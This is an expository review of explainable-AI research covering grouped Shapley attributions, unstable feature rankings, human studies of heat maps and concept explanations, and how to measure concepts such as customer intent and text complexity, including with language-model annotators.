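Jullum and colleagues write that there is "no gold standard for grouping features" and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. The most obvious approach is to group features by meaning. They did this with a model that predicts car insurance claims, sorting its 23 features into personal information, track record and details of the car. This reduced the number of subsets from about 8.4 million to 8. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered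 the predicted risk, while the track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it. An insurer could explain that to a customer, but groups that make sense to people can still depend on one another statistically. The value of the home and the value of the car are in different groups, for example, although both probably rise with income.

Another approach groups features by how closely they are related in the data. Crediting features individually can mislead when many of them carry the same information, because each gets only a small share of the credit. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) note that informative features can then fall to the bottom of the ranking, below less useful but independent ones. They cluster features by a measure based on mutual information,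 which is how much knowing one feature reveals about another. Unlike ordinary correlation, it also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line.

If the resulting groups are independent, their credits are the same whether the value function fills in absent groups from any example or only from matching ones. This removes one arbitrary choice from the method, although real groups are seldom fully independent. In the complaint, "kind" and "regards" would form one unit, so half the credit for "kind" would no longer go to "regards".

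Features can also belong together because the model combines them. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) against a reference of zeros. The output is 3 and each feature's Shapley value is 1. But changing x₂ or x₃ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while changing x₁ lowers it by only 1. Their method gives x₁ a credit of 1 and the pair x₂ and x₃ a joint credit of 2. It treats two sets of features A and B as interacting if

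$$\bigl|v(A \cup B) - v(A) - v(B)\bigr| > \varepsilon$$

where v is measured relative to the reference output and ε is a small threshold. For "Cancel immediately", the difference is 70 − 30 − 10 = 30 points, so the two words form a group.

To avoid testing every pair, the algorithm tests one feature against all the others at once. If it finds an interaction, it splits the others in half and repeats the test until it has found the individual partners. The running time is proportional to n log n for n features. Once no interactions remain between groups, a group's credit is the output for that group alone, with no averaging. The value function affects which groups the method finds. If absent features are filled in from matching examples, features that are linked only in the data can also count as interacting. Text is also difficult to group because most words interact with some other word,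 so with a low threshold the procedure might put the entire complaint into one group.

Text also has a ready-made hierarchy of paragraphs, sentences and words. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend the division of credit to such nested groups, splitting a paragraph's credit among its sentences and a sentence's credit among its words. If the rule preserves totals, the numbers at each level add up to those above. A manager could start with four paragraphs and look inside only the one with the most credit. However, a 20-word sentence has more than a million subsets of words, so the lowest level still requires sampling. The hierarchy also separates words that belong together but are in different paragraphs, such as a threat to leave at the start of the complaint and a deadline at the end.

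Sokol and Flach (2020) observe in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that the choice of units determines which question the explanation answers. Grouping features by meaning suits someone who has to explain a decision to a customer, while grouping them by interaction is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how the model combines its inputs.

### Fine and coarse explanations of a change

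Sometimes the question is why an output changed, and the model itself may be one of the causes. Suppose a customer's complaint scored 40 last year and a new one scores 80, but the company has replaced its model in the meantime. The new model gives the old complaint 50, and the old model gives the new complaint 60. Treating the model and the complaint as two units, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(50-40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-60) = 15$$

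$$\phi_{\text{complaint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(60-40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-50) = 25$$

*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) attributes a change in a model's output to changes in the inputs and in the model itself. Its coarse method treats all the inputs together as one cause and the model as another, so it needs only four outputs however many inputs there are. Its fine-grained method treats each input as a separate cause, so the number of outputs it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The two methods agree if the old and new models are both linear. Otherwise they can disagree. For example, if the output changes only when the model and two inputs have all changed, the model gets 1/2 of the credit under the coarse method and 1/3 under the fine-grained one.

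Budhathoki and colleagues tested both methods on 100 simulated pairs of models. They estimated the models from data and compared the resulting credits with the true ones. At both levels of detail, the errors were small when the true models were linear and varied much more when they were nonlinear. Coarse units reduced the computation but did not prevent errors caused by badly estimated models.

The researchers also studied the earnings of 595 American heads of household in 1976 and 1982. They attributed about 76% of the average growth in log earnings to a change in how earnings depended on personal characteristics, and 24% to changes in the characteristics themselves, mainly additional work experience. Because the models were linear, the credits for individual characteristics added up exactly to the 24%. Nobody knows the true division for real earnings, so this example illustrates the method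 but does not test its accuracy.

### Why correlated features cannot be ranked reliably

Correlation between features creates a problem that even exact Shapley values do not solve. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and the random seed used in training may decide which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) discusses a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the model is retrained 20 times on the same data, income may be the more important feature about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The principal reason a lender reports for refusing credit could then change with the seed alone.

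Their theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their Shapley values across a data set. It uses three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

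No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two features. Suppose one model relies more on income and a retrained version relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for the second model too, which is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

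The proof requires that two models that disagree exist. The researchers show that standard training methods produce such models when correlated features play interchangeable roles. If one feature has a clearly larger effect, retrained models may all rank it first despite the correlation. But unstable rankings are common, and the researchers found them in 68% of 77 public data sets.

Their solution gives up completeness. The analyst trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports two features as tied if the difference between their averages is less than 1.96 times its standard error. In simulations with two groups of five correlated features, the order of two features in the same group flipped in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3% and 4%. But in a breast cancer data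 set, the order of two closely related features, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, still flipped about 30% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50.

Reporting features as tied discards their order within the group. Five features can be ranked in 120 ways, so a five-way tie leaves out about 6.9 bits of information. If the features are interchangeable, their order would have changed with the next training run anyway. But the order may be accurate for the model in use, and someone debugging that model may need it. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the single model's values in such cases, with a warning that they are unstable.

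The lender's stated reasons must describe the model that made the decision, not an average of 25 models. The lender could group income and the debt ratio and calculate a single credit for them from that model. This avoids choosing arbitrarily between the two, but it gives the applicant less specific advice about what to change.

### Where grouping fails

Opposite effects within a group can cancel out. If one sentence of a paragraph raises the urgency score by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, the paragraph's credit is zero, the same as for a paragraph the model ignores. In the insurance example, one driver's doctorate and 42-mile drive to work both counted as personal information. That group lowered her predicted risk overall, but its single number cannot show whether the long drive raised that risk. Owen values would reveal opposite effects like these if the features' effects simply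 add up. As Naudot and colleagues point out, a high group score is also ambiguous, because it can come from several strong features or from a joint effect that none of them has alone.

Looking inside the groups does not always help, because the effects averaged into a single Shapley value can also cancel. Budhathoki and colleagues describe a model that changes from f(x) = x to f(x) = −x while its input changes from 1 to −1, so the output stays at 1. Changing only the model or only the input would make the output −1, but each gets a credit of zero because its effect is −2 when it changes first and +2 when it changes second.

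Methods for explaining image classifiers usually divide the image into segments and cover some with a solid color to treat them as absent. A popular choice is each segment's own average color, which can leave much of the picture recognizable. Sokol and Flach describe a photograph that a classifier labeled as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they covered all but one segment, the probability was still 77% with average colors but 9% with black. Using average colors would give the covered segments little total credit, even though the classifier relied on their contents.

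They then divided 100 images into between 5 and 40 segments each and covered some of the segments using eight coloring methods. Filling a segment with its average color hid less information than the other methods did, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller. Small segments tend to be nearly uniform in color, so averaging changes them little. An analyst who compares coarse and fine explanations made with average colors is therefore also comparing how much information the covering removed. Sokol and Flach advise against average colors. Fixed colors performed similarly to one another in their test, but any of them can distort the result if the classifier associates that color with a particular class.

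The main obstacle to answering the manager's question about intent is that no group of words is equivalent to an intent. "Please close my account" may come from a customer who is leaving or from one who opened a second account by mistake, and the word group would be the same in both complaints. Telling the two customers apart requires a judgment about the whole message, and therefore a proxy.

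## How much detail people can use

Every proxy is a possible source of error, so concepts are worth using only if people learn more from them than from words, sentences or pixels. Researchers usually test this by asking people to predict what a model will do. Someone who understands why the complaints model gave one message a score of 80 should be able to predict roughly how it will score the next message, even if the model scores it wrongly.

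### Predicting a classifier from heat maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran this test on image classifiers with 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied five images, each shown with the classifier's label and a heat map coloring each pixel by its attribution. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new images without heat maps. Each person did three rounds with maps from a single method, while a comparison group saw no maps. A method's utility is the accuracy of the people who saw its maps divided by the accuracy of the comparison group, so a utility of 1 means the maps did not help.

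The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It mislabeled half of the images shown, so recognizing the animals was not enough to predict its labels. People predicted 62% of the labels without maps and 82% with maps from the best method, a utility of 1.34. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart, and the best maps raised people's accuracy at predicting its labels from 75% to 85%. The third often confused two species of fox, and none of the six methods helped people predict its labels. The ranking of methods also changed with the task. Saliency, which colors pixels by the gradient, was the best method for leaves and one of the two weakest for huskies.

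Colin and colleagues also scored each method's faithfulness with a deletion test, but the scores predicted utility poorly. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. A better deletion score therefore does not guarantee that users will understand the model better, though this result covers only six methods and one kind of test. Faithfulness still matters, because nobody can learn a model's rule from an explanation that misdescribes it.

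The researchers suspect that maps failed on the foxes because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which properties of those parts did. If the map highlights the ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape or their width matters. The researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation.

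### Concepts instead of heat maps

If that explanation is right, concepts should help people with the foxes. Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this in *CRAFT* by repeating the experiment with a method that finds recurring visual patterns in a classifier's internal activity. Participants saw each pattern as a set of image fragments, and one group also saw heat maps of where the patterns occurred. The table gives the utility of several explanations in both studies.

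| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Best map for huskies (Grad-CAM) | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

People who saw concepts and their locations predicted 94% of the husky classifier's labels. The advantage over heat maps nearly disappeared for the leaves. For the foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation, so showing them what the classifier detects was not enough to fix the failure. The method may have missed the patterns that separate the two foxes, or people may have been unable to tell those patterns apart. Concepts may have worked so well for the huskies because the classifier's rule was easy to put into words.

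Fel and colleagues also tested whether narrower concepts make more sense to people. Participants saw five image fragments and had to find the one that did not share a concept with the others. The 37 laypeople succeeded 61% of the time with broad concepts and 67% with narrower ones. For 36 machine-learning experts the figures were 70% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How many concepts people can handle

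Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, had 125 online participants apply concept explanations by hand. For each of ten photographs, participants marked which concepts from a list were present, saw the scores of four possible labels change with each choice, and tried to work out which label the model had given. Three groups used lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example images for each label instead.

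| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognized | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Accuracy in identifying the model's label | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy is based on the label that scored highest given the participant's choices. Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, without improving accuracy. The lead over example images was small, given that accuracy within each group had a standard deviation of more than 20 points.

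The participants then chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how many of the model's predictions each one accounted for. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32, whereas some existing methods use more than a thousand. This limit reflects what participants preferred more than a sudden loss of their ability to recognize concepts, since the largest drop in recognition came between 8 and 16 concepts. A manager who is given the concept scores does not have to detect the concepts and might cope with a longer list.

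The breadth of each concept matters as well as the number of concepts. In crowdsourced experiments, people estimated a classifier's predictions better when the explanations balanced coarse and fine detail. The researchers collected the concepts from crowd workers and considered both the granularity of the features and the context of the example being explained. For instance, "vehicle" may be detailed enough for a photograph of a beach but not for one of a parking lot.

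### Words, phrases and sentences

Word-level explanations of text have a poor record with users. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five methods on tables and text. One of them, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behavior around a single input, helped people predict the classifier's output for tabular data. On text, no method clearly helped with both new inputs and altered versions of familiar ones. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers studied a classifier's labels for 40 film reviews with highlighted words, then predicted its labels for 20 more without highlights. They were right 68% of the time after seeing highlights from LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random highlights. Each group had only about ten people, so this is weak evidence that random highlights are better, but it gives no sign that the real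 ones taught people anything.

Part of the problem may be that highlighting a word doesn't explain why the word matters. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge explanations from a system that identifies fake reviews, and most disliked word highlighting. One participant wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". But some found the written explanations too long or repetitive.

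Sentences can be too coarse, however. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that correctly advised against a restaurant for a customer who dislikes raw meat. The two sentences that received the most credit contained the relevant facts, but the developer could not tell whether the model had used the fact that steak tartare was the only dish on the menu. The developer made "signature and only dish" a separate unit, and it received a high score. Moving the unit boundaries answered the question without any abstract concept.

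The CafGa software lets users draw such boundaries themselves. Ten people used it to make explanations, and four machine-learning practitioners then compared these with the output of two automatic methods. The practitioners judged the human-made explanation the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. The panel was small, and the study measured preference, not whether the explanations helped anyone better predict the model's behavior. Novices rated the software's ease of use 3 out of 7, compared with 5 for experienced users.

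### Making decisions with concepts

The manager only has to decide when to rely on the complaints model's scores, not predict them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation by having 363 people judge whether each of ten emails was fraudulent. Some had help from a model that detects six concepts, such as time pressure or a request to reply, and bases its verdict only on those.

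People judged 76% of the emails correctly on their own, 81% when they saw the model's verdict and 83% when they also saw the concepts. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts judged 68% of the emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict.

In a second experiment, 342 people identified sparrows, some with the help of visible concepts such as a striped chest. Accuracy was 73% without help, 79% with the verdict and 82% with concepts. Another group could also correct the concepts and see whether the verdict changed. Those who made at least one correction reached 86%, significantly more than people who saw only the verdict. They may simply have been more careful, though the same comparison showed no benefit for the emails.

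People were also better at spotting errors in the visible concepts. With the birds, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. With the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to identify. A customer's intent to leave is not easy to identify, so the complaints model is probably more like the email task than the bird task.

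### Confidence without accuracy

Explanations can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When participants also saw GPT-4's written explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

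The explanations helped when they included a rule that also applied to the second question, but misled participants when they included a convincing detail that was irrelevant to it. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

A similar gap appears in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Participants answered 49.8% of questions correctly after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, however, reports an experiment with about 200 people in which explanations had no effect on confidence, and concepts did not affect confidence in the email experiment either.

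Even experienced people may trust a model too much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctors and trainees with dermatology experience diagnose skin conditions with a model that displayed clinical concepts. The model diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. Participants agreed with it on 82% of the images where they left its concepts alone, but on only 66% where they adjusted one. Furby and colleagues suggest that adjusting concepts helps people see how far to trust the model, but participants may have adjusted concepts mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. In a parallel experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice, and those who saw its concepts made better moves than those who saw only the advice.

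Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human users. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini predicted other models' answers, and sentence scores helped it more than other forms of attribution. *ConSim* (2025) tests concept explanations in a similar way but describes the results as an approximation that does not replace human studies. Judging by Hong and Roth's data, the approximation can be poor. Their language-model judge agreed with people on only about 60% of the yes-or-no predictions. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people.

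### When the exact word matters

Some users need the detail a concept leaves out. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies two such uses for highlighted words. A person who disputes a decision can point to a word the model ignored, or argue that the highlighted words do not justify the outcome. A developer can find out whether the model used the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part.

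Suppose the complaints model responds to "switch" in a message about a faulty light switch. A word score would expose this error, which an explanation based on "intent to leave" would hide. Similarly, a loan applicant can correct a wrong income figure but can do little about "financial instability" without knowing which entries it came from. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes a test that resembles these tasks more than prediction does. Participants edit a text to lower a classifier's confidence in its verdict and see the effect of each change. A concept might tell them what kind of change to try, but they would still have to find which words to change.

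Highlighting exact words can also mislead people. Jacovi and Goldberg examined systems that select some words from a text and reach a verdict from those words alone. The highlights show exactly what the second step received, but the first step may already have made the decision. In their film review example, the first step could respond to the word "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", so the reviewer would dispute the wrong word. To check whether selections can give away the verdict, they trained a separate classifier only on the positions of the highlights. For one system that judged film reviews, this classifier predicted the verdict 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

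## Turning an abstract concept into something measured

To explain decisions in terms of intent or complexity, a company first needs a score for each concept on every complaint. That takes five steps: define the concept, choose observable signs of it, choose an annotator, score the complaints and check the scores. The company might define intent to leave as a plan to close the account within a month. The signs might include a question about the notice period or a mention of a competitor's prices. An employee could mark each complaint 1 if the signs suggest such a plan and 0 if they don't, and a second employee could mark a sample to check the first employee's scores.

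Social scientists have long measured abstract concepts such as intelligence and social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply the methods of social science to computing. In their terms, a construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, and a measurement model is the assumed link between the construct and observable data. The simplest measurement model for socioeconomic status sets it equal to income, which understates the status of an artist with great wealth and a small income. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people overlook such errors when they treat the measure as the construct itself, and that stating the assumptions lets people test them.

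### Three meanings of intent

"Intent" can refer to what the writer meant, what a reader thinks the writer meant, or the label a classifier assigns. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) treats these as three separate variables in a study of whether polite complaints get faster answers. The writer's intent shapes the text. A reader forms an impression from the text and decides how quickly to respond. The analyst usually knows neither the intent nor the impression and has to rely on a label computed from the words.

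Suppose a customer writes "After eleven years I am starting to look at what your competitors charge" to get a discount and has no plan to leave, so the true intent to leave is 0. An employee reads the message, expects the customer to leave, and marks it 1. A classifier that searches for "cancel" and "switch" finds neither and returns 0. The classifier's output is correct only because it didn't detect the hint that the employee noticed.

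The company needs to know what writers meant if it wants to forecast how many customers it will lose. But the relevant variable for explaining the complaints model is closer to what a reader would perceive, because a customer's plans can affect the urgency score only through the text.

Pryzant and colleagues show that readers' perceptions can stand in for writers' intentions if the two agree, but the two often differ. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people played customers in chats with a student worker posing as an automated agent. Each participant labeled the emotions in their own messages from one chat, and three outside annotators labeled the same messages. The annotators' agreement was 0.61 with one another but 0.21 with the writers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

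The outsiders agreed with each other almost perfectly about gratitude (0.96), probably because people express it with set phrases like "thank you". But in 56% of the cases where the outsiders or the writers reported gratitude, only the outsiders did. Part of the gap may come from training, which only the outsiders had.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with 729 social media posts whose writers had labeled their own emotions. Against those labels, human annotators had an F1 score of about 0.3 and language models 0.40. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels found, and a perfect match scores 1. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but no annotator can identify an emotion that the post gives no sign of.

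### Four measures of complexity

Complexity is ambiguous too, because a complaint can be hard to read even if the case it describes is simple. Compare these two:

> **A.** You billed me twice in May, and I paid both bills. My bank then took one payment back. Your shop says I still owe it, but your letter says I don't. The account is in my wife's name, but she closed it in April.

> **B.** I would appreciate it if you replaced the refrigerator that the technician who visited on Saturday described as defective.

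| Measure | A | B | More complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 44 | 19 | A |
| Readability formula (school grade) | 0.7 | 14.2 | B |
| Levels of nested clauses | 2 | 4 | B |
| Expert's rating of the case, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 1 | A |

The readability formula is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

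Complaint A has 5 sentences and 48 syllables, and complaint B has 1 sentence and 36 syllables. B also nests one clause inside another three times. The clause "who visited on Saturday" is inside the clause about the technician's description, which is inside "if you replaced the refrigerator". The expert's ratings are invented but easy to justify, because resolving A means reconciling a reversed payment, contradictory statements and a closed account, while B only requires a new refrigerator.

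The formula and the nesting measure how hard the text is to read, but the manager wants to know how hard the case is to resolve. Ranking by length happens to match the expert's ranking here, but adding a paragraph of courtesies to B would reverse the length ranking.

Simple counts are imperfect even as measures of reading difficulty. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) used rank correlation to compare such measures with human judgments on five sets of English texts. In absolute value, since the sign depends on each scale's direction, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.46 for word count, from 0.32 to 0.58 for a Flesch–Kincaid score, and from 0.49 to 0.73 for ratings by the language model Llama 3.3.

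Word count did best on explanations written by GPT-4, where people also found longer texts harder. On explanations that people had written or selected, its correlation was only 0.15, so a proxy that works for one kind of text can fail for another. When people explained their judgments, they most often mentioned vocabulary, but they also mentioned helpful analogies and the level at which schools teach the topic, which word and syllable counts cannot measure.

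*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* suggests chat length as a proxy for unresolved complexity, because the chats meant to end badly included the longest ones. But the student workers steered those chats toward a bad ending, sometimes with deliberately unhelpful replies, so the extra length may reflect poor service more than a complicated case.

### Kinds of proxy

Word lists are the easiest proxies to apply, since software can check any number of complaints against a finished list with very little computation. Pryzant and colleagues describe them as precise but incomplete, because the listed words usually indicate the property but people also express it in other ways. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) likewise reports that exact word matching often fails for implicit or fragmented language. Precision also depends on the word, as the complaint about a faulty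 light switch showed.

A trained classifier can recognize more ways of expressing a concept than a word list can, but it needs labeled examples. Pryzant and colleagues label texts with a word list, train a classifier on those labels, and then use the classifier to relabel texts that the list missed but that resemble the ones it caught. This requires no labeling by hand, but any false alarms from the list remain.

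Classifiers can also fail when their training examples differ from the texts they later judge. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, collected 4,484 tweets that their own writers had marked as sarcastic or not. One writer thanked an author for an entertaining book signing at which the author had berated them. Leading classifiers of the time scored up to 0.874 on older data sets, which relied on hashtags or outside annotators for labels, but at most 0.364 on these tweets. Human annotators scored 0.616 on the same tweets.

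Embedding similarity requires no labeled examples. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The analyst writes some sentences that express the concept, such as "I am moving to another company", and others that express its opposite, such as "I plan to remain a customer". The score of a complaint d is then

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|Q^+|}\sum_{q \in Q^+}\cos(d,q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q^-|}\sum_{q \in Q^-}\cos(d,q)$$

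where Q⁺ and Q⁻ are the two sets of sentences and cos is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026), in *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*, used this method to look for honor, individualism and collectivism in court records, starting from translated psychological questionnaires.

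Scoring takes little computation once the model is running, but the similarity also reflects topic, wording and format. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) compared 702 questionnaire items and definitions. For 70% of the items in a personality test made up of adjective pairs, the most similar item came from a different area of psychology, usually a one-word entry on a clinician's rating scale. Similarly, a complaint about a competitor's charger might score high on intent to leave just because it mentions another company.

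A language model can apply a written definition directly, using one model call per complaint, but it may substitute its own idea of the concept. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes this risk for definitions that differ from what a model learned in training. It also warns that models predict ratings that are too low when people use negative language about an experience they rated highly.

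Human annotators can draw on context and experience, but they cost the most. Li and colleagues paid annotators $2 to label 5 to 10 posts, or 20 to 40 cents a post. At that rate, three labels for each of 1,000 complaints would cost $600 to $1,200, and a 400-word complaint probably takes longer to judge than a post. Annotators also differ in how much evidence they require. In the study of court records, one annotator found collectivism in 205 of 440 documents, while the other two found it in 29 and 73.

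### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, based on students' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was unreliable.

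The usual check of reliability for labels is whether several annotators agree. Raw agreement can mislead when a concept is rare, because annotators who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, the scale used for the customer chats above, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two employees each find an intent to leave in 10% of complaints and disagree on 9% of them. By chance they would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so alpha is 1 − 9/18, or 0.5. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses two data sets in which alpha for politeness is only 0.26 and 0.38, even though politeness sounds easier to judge than intent.

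Annotators can share a mistake, so high agreement between them does not establish validity. One way to check validity is to compare the scores with other measures of the same concept. Labels for the intent to leave, for example, should be more common among customers who later close their accounts, and should match what customers say when asked by phone. The other measures need to be sound too. Jacobs and Wallach note that a score for the risk of reoffending that uses arrests as a proxy for crime will probably agree with other scores based on arrests, which hides the flaw they share. In the refrigerator example, the readability formula and the measure of clause nesting agree, but both are wrong.

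A valid measure should also not correlate with things unrelated to the concept. If owners of phones and routers are equally likely to leave, the intent labels should not depend on the product. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) recommends checking whether a proxy correlates more strongly with its target than with related concepts. A complexity score that tracks readability more closely than it tracks experts' ratings of the case would fail this check.

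Jacobs and Wallach show how such a check can expose a bad proxy. Some American health systems use predicted cost as a proxy for need when they choose patients for extra care. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, a lower share than racial disparities in health would suggest. Costs depend on access to care as well as need, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as always a matter of degree, so no single check can establish it.

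### How well language models label concepts

Recent language models agree with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another, at least when the annotators haven't been trained for the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this on 14 concepts, such as negative campaigning and moral rhetoric, each from a different political science study. Three PhD students and 13 language models labeled 100 texts for each concept using the same written instructions.

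The students' average alpha was 0.61 on the seven concepts they agreed on most, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with them. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28 and the models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that the students also disagreed on, which suggests that the texts or instructions were ambiguous. The models agreed with the students more than crowd workers did. But the students had no training or practice round, so trained experts would probably have set a higher standard.

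Results are less consistent for more specialized texts. The table shows how well two kinds of proxy matched expert labels in Mutaf and colleagues' court records. For both, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The embedding scores measure how well a model ranks documents, while the language-model scores measure the accuracy of yes-or-no labels, so small differences between the two mean little.

| Concept | Agreement among experts (alpha) | Best embedding model adapted to the records | Qwen 3.8 27B, instructions only | Qwen 3.8 27B, with examples |
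|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honor | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Individualism | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Collectivism | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the language model's accuracy on individualism from chance to good, but lowered it on the other two concepts. A company could not have predicted this without expert labels to test against. The low alpha for collectivism also makes the expert labels for that concept an unreliable standard. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that models did better on features of rituals that human coders agreed about. Even for synchronized singing, where the coders agreed almost perfectly, the models' average F1 score was only 0.57.

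Consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, repeated runs of one model agreed at 0.994 or higher, out of a maximum of 1. Different models agree less. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that five models had a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.61 for self-esteem and 0.42 for seeking recognition.

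Labels with a modest error rate can lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues used 18 models from 2025 or earlier to label texts for 37 tasks, then tested whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. Even with the most capable models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels, most often because the model's labels didn't show a real difference. The researchers had removed texts that annotators disagreed on, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of these errors. The company would face the same risk if it used such labels to test whether its model favors customers who intend to leave.

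Labeling errors do the most damage when they depend on who produced the text. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses a study in which four language models labeled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of 19 concepts, the errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed. Errors in labeling low educational ambition differed so much between refugees and hosts that they could have reversed the apparent relationship between refugee status and low ambition. A classifier trained on the experts' labels had this problem with only one concept.

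Pita also describes a case in which ChatGPT and human raters made the same mistake when judging romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both took negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts.

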